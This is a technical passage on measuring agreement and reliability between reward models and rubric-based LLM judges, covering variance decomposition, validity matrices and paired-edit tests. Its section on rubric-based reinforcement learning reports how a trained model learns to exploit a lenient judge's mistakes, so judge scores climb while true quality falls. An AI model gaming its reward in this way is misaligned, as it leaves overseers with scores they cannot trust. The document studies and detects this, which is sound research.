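The paper describes FsfairX as independent, but its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO also includes UltraFeedback pairs. HelpSteer2 is a fairer test because it isn't among the training sets that the paper names. Agreement on HelpSteer2 was in the same range.

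Some of the disagreement comes from pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. GPT-4 sometimes gave two UltraFeedback answers the same score, so the choice of the "better" one was arbitrary. If 20% of the labels were chosen at random and FsfairX matched 80% of the others, overall agreement would be 74%. In HelpSteer2, the rewards for the two answers were often close.

The aggregation rule may also affect the disagreement rate. If the mean scores for HelpSteer2 cover all five attributes, verbosity and complexity get two fifths of the weight, although neither correlates strongly with helpfulness in the ratings. FsfairX might have agreed more often with pairs made from the helpfulness score alone.

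As a check, the researchers scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork-Reward. The gaps between chosen and rejected answers had a similar distribution, though Skywork-Reward produced more extreme gaps in both directions. Similar distributions don't show that the two reward models agree on individual pairs. If each contradicted 25% of the labels, the distributions could look the same whether the models contradicted the same pairs and always agreed, or contradicted entirely different pairs and agreed only half the time. The check also left out the two datasets built from attribute ratings.

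The 70% to 80% range describes agreement on helpfulness and can't serve as an estimate for harmlessness. An automatic classifier rated 95% to 98% of the data safe, so even complete disagreement on the unsafe examples would lower overall agreement by only a few points.

### What 75% agreement can mean

A figure of about 75% may seem to show that ratings and rewards measure different things. But two instruments that measure exactly the same thing would agree about this often if each were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

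$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745$$

By the same calculation, if two instruments agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the shares of pairs that instruments A and B get wrong, and let $c$ be the share that both get wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_A - e_B + 2c$$

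If a reward model and a rubric are each right on 85% of pairs, they can agree on as few as 70% of pairs, if they never make the same mistake, or on all of them, if they make all the same mistakes. They will tend to make the same mistakes if both score long answers higher. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their expected agreement is 87%.

High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Shared errors also make low agreement harder to dismiss as noise. If both instruments were 85% accurate and their errors correlated at 0.5, those errors would account for about 13 of the 25 points of disagreement, and something else would have to explain the rest.

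A real conflict between constructs can produce the same figure. Suppose one instrument measures caution, the other measures completeness, and these qualities favour different answers in 20% of pairs. If each instrument is 95% accurate about its own quality, the two instruments agree on about 74% of pairs.

Repeated measurement would help distinguish the two cases. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, taking the majority of three independent readings from each instrument would raise agreement from 74.5% to about 89%. In the example with conflict, it would raise agreement from 74% to only 79%. A reward model normally gives the same score each time it rates the same answer, so independent readings would require several reward models trained on different samples of preference pairs. Even then, a developer could mistake a bias shared by all of them for a difference in constructs.

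Djuhera and colleagues trained two language models on a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, with and without the pairs on which FsfairX contradicted the label. Leaving those pairs out raised average benchmark scores by 0.72 points for one model and 0.37 for the other. This suggests that some of the labels were wrong, but the gains are small, and the researchers didn't test removing the same number of pairs at random. The benchmarks also test skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge, so they can't show which answer people would have preferred.

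### Disagreements that lean in one direction

Another way to tell noise from conflict is to look for a pattern in the disagreements. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) did this for code by testing 13 automated evaluators, two of them small reward models, on pairs of suggestions where a developer had already chosen one.

A language model first compared the suggestions in each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling. The researchers then fitted one statistical model to predict the developers' choices from those qualities, and another for each evaluator. In chat-based coding, the evaluators preferred longer explanations and the developers preferred shorter ones. This looks like a conflict, because random mistakes would pull an evaluator's coefficients towards zero but wouldn't reverse them. In all, eight qualities had significantly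 different weights for people and for the evaluators. Eleven of the 13 evaluators are language models that pick a winner, so this pooled result is weak evidence about reward models.

In the same study, whether a reward model or an LLM judge looks better can depend on how verdicts are counted. On code completions, the reward model GRM-Gemma-2B agreed with the developer 60.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 68.1% of the time when the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same after they swapped the order of the suggestions. Its overall accuracy was 55.6%, apparently because inconsistent verdicts counted as wrong. Order doesn't affect the reward models' results, so the stricter count doesn't lower their accuracy.

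On requests to edit existing code, both reward models had accuracy below 50%, and no judge exceeded 57% even on its consistent verdicts. Two scoring methods that are each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 50.5% of pairs. Higher agreement at that accuracy would suggest a shared bias.

### Plans that look helpful and plans that help

A shared bias is easier to detect when there is an outcome to compare against. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, half mathematics problems and half trivia. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help more, then worked through one of the two, assigned at random, with a calculator or a web search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

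A plan counted as more helpful if it let people answer more accurately and quickly. Because different people followed each plan, a statistical model estimated each person's skill and adjusted for it. Six reward models scored the plans, and GPT-4o judged which plan would help users more. A GPT-4o agent with similar tools also tried to follow each plan.

The table shows how often the reward models picked the same plan as each other measure. Each range runs from the lowest of the six models to the highest.

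| Compared with | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 66.0–72.0% | 51.7–59.0% |
| The plan most users preferred | 53.3–66.7% | 59.7–66.3% |
| The plan that helped users more | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that helped the GPT-4o agent more | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |

The first row compares reward models with a judge that had a written criterion but not a detailed rubric. They agreed much more often on mathematics plans than on trivia plans, so an agreement rate measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. GPT-4o could declare a tie, which counted as half a match and pulled these figures towards 50%.

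The reward models were barely better than chance at picking the plan that helped users. With about 150 questions in each domain, random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, and only one of the twelve results is outside that range. Users did no better, at 52.0% for mathematics and 55.7% for trivia. People succeeded about equally often with the plan they had preferred and the plan they had rejected, so individual taste doesn't explain their failure.

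Length may account for some of this. On trivia questions, GPT-4o and the reward models preferred plans with more steps, but plans with fewer steps worked better for both users and the agent. The models also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Five simple features of this kind explained 58% of the variation in the models' preferences on trivia, but only 5% of the variation in how much a plan helped users. Two scoring methods that both favour length and repetition can agree often without identifying the better plan.

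The measure of helpfulness is noisy because people followed each plan only about seven times on average. Balepur and colleagues argue that the plans differed enough to compare, because the better plan in each pair had clearly better results than the worse one. However, they used those same results to decide which plan was better, which would create a gap even between two equally good plans. If the helpfulness label were right only 75% of the time, and its errors were independent of the reward model's, a reward model that matched the label on 55% of pairs would be right on 60%, which is still poor.

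These questions have a single correct answer, so success is easy to measure. The same gap may not exist for an essay or a conversation, where an answer can be helpful partly because the reader enjoys it.

### Pairs on which people disagree

The calculations so far assume that every pair has a better answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner, with at least one expressing more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the high-disagreement ratings that the published dataset leaves out.

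The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and found that annotators disagreed mainly for reasons other than careless errors. Differences over length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. A pair can have more than one cause. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long, so two sensible people could easily prefer different ones.

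A reward model could reflect such a split by giving the two answers similar scores. To test this, the researchers calculated how often a pair that strongly divided annotators had a smaller reward gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. If the gap were unrelated to disagreement, the result would be 0.5. Ordinary reward models, including Skywork-Reward (27 billion parameters) and NVIDIA's Nemotron (70 billion), scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so their gaps were as large on divided pairs as on agreed pairs, or slightly larger. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

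A language-model judge that could declare a tie also picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of those MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). A reward model and a judge can therefore pick opposite winners with apparent confidence when people are split, and neither choice is clearly wrong.

The best evidence here about harmlessness comes from refusals. Among divided pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge preferred the answer that complied over the one that refused 68% of the time, and the refusal 18% of the time. Between two refusals, it preferred the one that offered a solution 74% of the time. By contrast, reward models trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs choose nearly every refusal on XSTest. On requests like these, such a reward model and this judge would probably agree much less than 75% of the time, and repeated measurement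 would not remove the disagreement.

Reward models that return a range of scores can identify some divided pairs. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2 on the same test, but it picked the preferred answer less often than an ordinary reward model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference. Their version matched the ordinary models' accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is better but still far from reliable detection.

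### How training widens a disagreement

Training a model on one scoring method can turn a small disagreement with another method into a large one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to score well on rubrics written for each prompt. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks weren't used in training.

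On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, and asked how many of them the panel rejected:

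$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion met after marking it unmet at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it unmet. Requiring all three to reject it keeps the estimate conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger trained models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under GPT-4o-mini.

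HealthBench scores support the panel's verdict. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

#### Why the gap grows

The agreement rate between two judges depends on the answers they score, and training changes those answers. Suppose a rubric requires both the right drug and its dose, but a lenient judge gives full marks for the drug alone, while a strict judge doesn't. If 2% of answers omit the dose before training, the judges agree on 98% of answers. A model trained with the lenient judge gets the same reward with or without the dose, so it may start to omit the dose more often. If 60% of its answers omit the dose after training, the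 judges agree on only 40%, although neither judge has changed.

Selecting for high scores has a similar effect even without a specific loophole. If a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively, the score correlates with quality at 0.89. Even so, error accounts on average for a fifth of any lead, which is 0.2 points for an answer that scores 1 point above average and 0.6 for one that scores 3 points above. In real training, the gap between score and quality can grow faster than this, because improvement gets harder while the judge's mistakes remain easy to exploit.

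The figures from Mahmoud and colleagues fit this account. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria on the untrained model's answers, but 39% of the new credits were already false at the first check. That share can rise even if the model finds no new mistakes to exploit. For example, if 100 new credits include 39 false ones, and valid credits later fall from 61 to 21 while false credits stay constant, the false share rises to 65%.

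*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one during training, points out that a fixed bias can't widen the gap between their scores, because it only moves one judge's scores up or down. This holds when one judge is stricter by a constant amount, but a constant preference can still widen the gap. For example, if a judge always adds a point for each extra paragraph, its scores will move further from a neutral judge's as the answers get longer.

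Researchers seldom know a judge's mistakes in advance, so the effects of those mistakes are hard to trace. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in the training judge to study how they lead to exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues used only prompted language models as judges. Trained reward models also make errors, so the same reasoning applies to them, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

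#### When the rubric is the problem

A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models compare the untrained medical model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The two methods must therefore have picked opposite winners on at least 64% of prompts.

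Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

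This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. The verdict without a rubric isn't neutral either, because a panel biased against long answers would penalise the trained model even where the extra detail was useful. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, especially since the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside panel. They have the model in training write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no indication that training should stop. But the signal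 can't detect a poor rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving until the final checkpoint, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model.

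## How to check an instrument for consistency

A developer can't tell from a disagreement rate alone why the instruments disagree, but can learn more by testing each one separately. The easiest test is to score the same answers again.

### Repeated scoring

The developer has the judge score each answer several times under identical conditions and counts how often the score changes. For yes-or-no criteria, the share of identical verdicts is often easier to interpret than kappa, which can be low when one verdict is rare. If a judge marks 95 of 100 criteria as met in each of two runs and gives the same verdict on 96 of them, kappa is only 0.58. *The Stability Trap* (2026), which tests judges on whether answers follow instructions, relies mainly on raw agreement for this reason.

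Repeating a test measures only random variation, so it won't detect that a judge always favours the first of two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in production use that had reliability above 0.95 over repeated runs but also a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

The developer should also count missing scores. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to score a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another scored them all. Judges probably refuse sensitive material most often, so leaving out unscored items may remove many of the answers that matter most for harmlessness.

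For an ordinary reward model, the nearest equivalent of a repeat is a second model trained on different preference pairs.

### Splitting the variance

The developer has to vary both the rubric and the judge to find out how much scores depend on each. In a crossed design, every judge scores every answer with every rubric more than once. The developer can then use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to divide the variance in the scores among its sources. The table gives an invented example of the result.

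| Source | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.50 | Differences between answers that persist across rubrics and judges |
| Answer by rubric | 0.20 | Some answers do better under one rubric than another |
| Answer by judge | 0.10 | Some answers do better with one judge than another |
| Residual | 0.20 | Everything else, including random variation |

If the developer averages over $n_r$ rubrics and $n_j$ judges, the reliability of the average is

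$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{ar}/n_r + \sigma^2_{aj}/n_j + \sigma^2_e/(n_r n_j)}$$

where the four variances are those in the table, in order. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses a formula of the same form.

With one rubric and one judge, reliability is 0.50. This is the expected correlation between two sets of scores that different judges give the same answers using different rubrics. Using three rubrics raises reliability to 0.68, and using three judges raises it to 0.63. Both options need three scores per answer, so extra rubrics are the better use of money in this case. Using three of each raises reliability to 0.80 but needs nine scores per answer.

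Extra repeats help less. Even if the whole residual is random variation, three repeats with one rubric and one judge raise reliability only to 0.58, and unlimited repeats only to 0.63. Yet two repeats would correlate at 0.80, so a developer who only repeated the scoring would think the instrument much more reliable than it is.

Using a single rubric hides variance in the same way, because the calculation can't separate lasting differences between answers from those that only this rubric produces. It would put the variance between answers at 0.70 instead of 0.50, and one judge's reliability would also appear to be 0.70.

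Scoring each combination of conditions at least twice also makes it possible to separate the residual into random error and effects that appear only in one particular combination. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, collected 14,400 scores, one for each combination, so it could not distinguish the two.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, splits the variance in scores for 1,200 responses by source. Three judges scored each response three times with the same rubric, and the analysis also included reconstructed scores from a fourth. Differences between responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance. Of the remainder, 54% was related to the choice of judge and 46% came from repeating the same judge. Combining three votes from one judge therefore addresses only the second part, about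 half the noise. The rubric never changed, so the 67.2% may include variance that depends on that rubric.

The choice of judge often matters more than the number of repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, most commonly the choice of judge. It recommends running a small pilot with a broad set of judges, then recalculating with each judge left out in turn.

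Recalculating the results without one judge can change the conclusion. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared three judges using five scoring formats, and the choice of judge explained 22% to 50% of the variance in agreement with reference scores. Without Nemotron, one of the three judges, that share fell below 0.5%, and the choice of format explained at least 99%.

Reliability estimates can also be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a reliability of 0.251 for the safety scores of five models, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A developer who compares individual answers can avoid much of this imprecision by scoring a few hundred of them.

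#### Strictness

The formula for $G$ excludes differences in overall strictness. For decisions based on a fixed cutoff, the developer should add the variance of these differences to the error. If strictness has a variance of 0.10 across rubrics and 0.15 across judges, reliability with one rubric and one judge falls from 0.50 to 0.50/1.25, or 0.40.

Judges' leniency can vary a lot even when their accuracy doesn't. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 reasoning models judge whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but more detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

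A developer can include an ordinary reward model as another scorer in a crossed design, even though its zero point is arbitrary, if they first put all scores for the same prompt on a common scale.

### Schematic adherence

Some judges give an overall verdict as well as a score for each attribute. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called schematic adherence, which measures how fully the attribute scores explain the overall verdict.

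Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, set out the calculation. For each answer $i$, with overall verdict $o_i$ and attribute scores $f_{i1}, \ldots, f_{ik}$, they fit

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

A second version of the equation adds the squares and products of the attribute scores, in case an attribute matters more at some levels than others. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two versions' $R^2$ values, where $R^2$ is the share of variance in the verdict that the equation explains.

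The 2025 study applied this check to judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Values ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest value is close to the 73% for human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, though the rated material was different.

Feuer and colleagues interpret low schematic adherence as a sign that the judge is departing from its rubric. It could also mean that the rubric lacks an attribute. Suppose a judge's verdicts on answers about cleaning products depend on helpfulness, harmlessness and tone, but the rubric has no line for tone. If the two listed attributes explain 40% of the variance in the verdicts, tone explains another 35% and the rest is noise, schematic adherence is 0.40. Adding a line for tone would raise it to 0.75 without changing how the judge reaches its verdicts.

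Two other explanations are worth testing before blaming the judge. Random variation in the verdict limits how much any equation can explain, and repeated scoring shows how large that variation is. The judge's weights may also depend on the prompt. Fitting the equation separately for each kind of prompt would show whether they do.

A high value doesn't prove that the judge is good, because a strong halo effect would also make the attributes predict the verdict almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most criteria, which suggests that the scores were largely redundant.

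A small sample can also inflate the result. With five attributes, the longer equation has 20 terms besides the constant. It would explain about 20% of the variance on average if it were fitted to 100 random verdicts. The developer should therefore fit the equation on some answers and measure its accuracy on others.

The same regression can help find the source of a disagreement between judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) predicts the verdicts of 19 judges from 87 attributes, first using each judge's own readings of the attributes and then using the majority reading. Judges that still differ when they share readings are probably weighing the attributes differently. The individual weights should be interpreted with caution, because the regression can't reliably separate the effects of attributes that rise and fall together.

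A developer can check a reward model by regressing its rewards on the rubric's attribute scores, comparing only answers to the same prompt. If the scores explain little of the variation in reward, that suggests the reward depends on something the rubric omits or scores badly.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Schematic adherence tests whether one instrument's scores fit together, while a multitrait-multimethod matrix tests whether two instruments measure the same qualities. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the matrix in 1959. Here, the traits are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the methods are a rubric and a reward model. Both methods must score each answer on both traits, so the developer needs two reward models or one with two attribute heads.

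The matrix combines two ideas that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies to language-model judges. A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measurements of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it doesn't also pick up constructs it isn't meant to measure. The correlations below are invented, and all compare answers to the same prompt.

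| | Rubric, helpfulness | Rubric, harmlessness | Reward model, helpfulness | Reward model, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, helpfulness | 1 | | | |
| Rubric, harmlessness | 0.65 | 1 | | |
| Reward model, helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Reward model, harmlessness | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |

The rubric's and the reward model's helpfulness scores correlate at 0.40, and their harmlessness scores correlate at 0.35. Helpfulness and harmlessness correlate more strongly within each instrument, at 0.65 for the rubric and 0.60 for the reward model. The matrix fails the test because the rubric's helpfulness score predicts its own harmlessness score better than it predicts the reward model's helpfulness score.

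Helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.65 within the rubric scores and 0.60 within the reward model, but only at 0.25 and 0.20 across the two methods. If the two qualities really went together in these answers, the correlations across methods should also be strong. Most of the 0.65 therefore comes from something specific to the rubric scores, such as a halo effect, and most of the 0.60 from something specific to the reward model, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

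Random error doesn't explain the failure. It lowers every correlation, but dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities corrects for this. If the reliabilities are 0.85 for the rubric's helpfulness score and 0.75 for the reward model's, the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.50, which is still below 0.60.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, makes a similar comparison with real data. The study measures five traits, including guardedness and verbosity, in 25 language models, using the models' own answers to a questionnaire, ratings from people, and ratings from language-model judges. It compares models rather than single answers.

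The questionnaire was internally consistent, with a coefficient of at least 0.93 for every trait, but its scores correlated with people's ratings of the same traits at only 0.09 on average. Correcting for noise raised the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71 but left those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. People and judges agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.51.

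For responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras considers this difference suggestive rather than established because it comes from only 25 models. The difference is still a reason to add human ratings to the matrix as a third method, since a rubric judge and a reward model may share a bias.

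### Paired edits

Correlations show which scores move together across existing answers, but editing an answer gives more direct evidence of what changes its scores. A good instrument's verdict should change when, and only when, an edit changes the relevant quality.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) measured invariance and sensitivity. Invariance, $S$, is the share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity, $R$, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. Neither is informative alone, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance.

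The experiment concerns whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, so it doesn't measure helpfulness or harmlessness. Some edits widened a claim, such as from one basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by removing a hedge. Neutral edits changed its formatting, register or clause order. Three people judged whether each edit had changed the claim, without knowing which version was edited. The final test used the 246 meaningful edits and 96 neutral ones that had the intended effect and met the standard for agreement.

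Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of neutral edits left its verdict unchanged. Invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the real changes. The table shows how often their verdicts changed after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
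| Extending the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | No | 5.3% |
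| Changing the format | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges were more sensitive to wider claims than to more certain ones. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Measuring only invariance would have missed this difference, because both judges kept more than 90% of their verdicts after neutral edits.

Low sensitivity may partly result from coarse scoring. A judge that uses only a few points on a scale can detect a change and still return the same grade. One judge's scores allowed only two distinct cutoffs. Requiring high invariance also lowers sensitivity, because a cutoff that excludes small accidental changes will also exclude some real ones.

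The hardest part may be writing neutral edits. The researchers tried lengthening sentences with filler such as "as is well known", but annotators often thought it changed the claim. After a filter removed such phrases, annotators still disagreed about whether extra description was neutral. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit.

The same difficulty would arise with helpfulness. In Answer A, about cleaning products, moving the warnings from the end to the beginning should have little effect on either score, and deleting them should lower both. Adding instructions for deliberately producing a toxic gas should lower the harmlessness score, but how it should affect the helpfulness score depends on whether the definition of helpfulness gives credit for assisting harm.

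Paired edits also work for reward models. Because nearly any edit changes a reward slightly, the developer should compare the effect of a meaningful edit with the usual effect of neutral ones. This extends the earlier test with pairs that differ in one attribute, and it complements criterion reversal, which changes the rubric instead of the answer.

#### Checking the labels as well

Developers often check an instrument by measuring its accuracy on public preference pairs, but some of that accuracy can come from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only features such as length and formatting. The predictors matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, 67.4% of people's votes in MT-Bench and 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench. Always choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs.

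An instrument that scores 70% on MT-Bench is less than 3 points better than a predictor that cannot assess the content, so a developer should report that predictor's accuracy next to the instrument's. The small difference doesn't make the labels wrong, since people may prefer longer answers.

### What reliability coefficients can't show

In September 2026, Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed that some reliability coefficients depend more on the answers than on the judge. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria ranks answers. With $K$ criteria, it is

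$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten elements, using answers Zhu had constructed so that every correct mark was known. On the 180 answers for which the judge's output was readable, it got 4.72% of the marks wrong. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so correcting every error would have barely changed it.

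The KR-20 value depends mostly on the answers. Their correct totals averaged 5.51 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.16, so the sum in the formula is about 2.47 and $s^2$ is about 4.67. This gives 0.52 without using any judge's scores. In simulations that kept the error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the variation in answer quality changed.

The near-perfect match is partly a coincidence. KR-20 would have been about 0.47 if the judge's errors had been independent, but they clustered on certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again.

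The same objection applies to the reliability figures from variance splitting. In the invented case, suppose the answers become more alike and their variance falls from 0.50 to 0.10. With one rubric and one judge, reliability drops from 0.50 to 0.17, although neither instrument has changed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar effect in benchmarks with language-model judges. When the comparison was limited to ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of questions. The variances are therefore more useful than the ratio alone, and a fixed standard such as "reliability above 0.7" makes little sense without them.

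Two other statistics resemble the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions but measure different things. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often the decisions match those that a much larger pool of criteria would give. The table shows the results for a pass mark of five.

| Measure | Judge's marks | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
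| Share of correct decisions | 92.8% | 100% |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

Both statistics are lower for the correct marks than for the judge's, so neither can show how often the judge makes the right decision.

Zhu recommends that any report on a judge include four things:

- the number of criteria, answers and groups of related questions, the spread of the correct totals, and the average correlation between criteria
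- each reliability coefficient next to its value for the correct marks
- a clear label for the dependability index, with no comparison between it and accuracy
- the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each criterion, with intervals that treat answers to the same question as a group

Only the error rates measure the judge directly. This judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

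Helpfulness rarely has correct marks in this sense. A developer can instead use careful human marks for specific criteria, or vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change. Zhu warns that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

The experiment is narrow. It used one judge, and many answers repeated checklist sentences word for word. Another 30 answers had no readable marks, and counting them as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on these details, because the KR-20 formula has no term for the judge.

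### Diagnosing one disagreement

These checks describe an instrument over many answers, but the following procedure applies them to a single pair. In the example about cleaning products, Answer A is the full explanation and Answer B is the referral to a poison line. The rubric gives A 4 points and B 3.5, while the reward model gives A 1.8 and B 2.3.

1. **Check the inputs.** Confirm that both instruments received the whole prompt and both complete answers. Make sure that no refusal or unreadable output from the judge counted as a low score.
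2. **Repeat the scoring.** Run the judge ten times, with reworded instructions in some runs and a separate call for each criterion in others. If A wins only six times, the rubric has no stable preference. B's lead under the reward model is also small, so a second reward model might reverse it.
3. **Vary the weights.** If the developer would also accept a weight on helpfulness below 0.4, at which B wins under the rubric, the disagreement may come from the aggregation rule.
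4. **Verify the attribute scores.** Have a person compare each score with the rubric and the text. If the judge overlooked a dangerous detail in A, correcting that score may settle the matter.
5. **Edit the answers.** Remove B's apology but keep its advice. If B loses its lead, the reward model was probably rewarding the style of a refusal. If the lead survives but disappears when A omits a dangerous detail, the reward model probably penalises that detail more than the rubric does.
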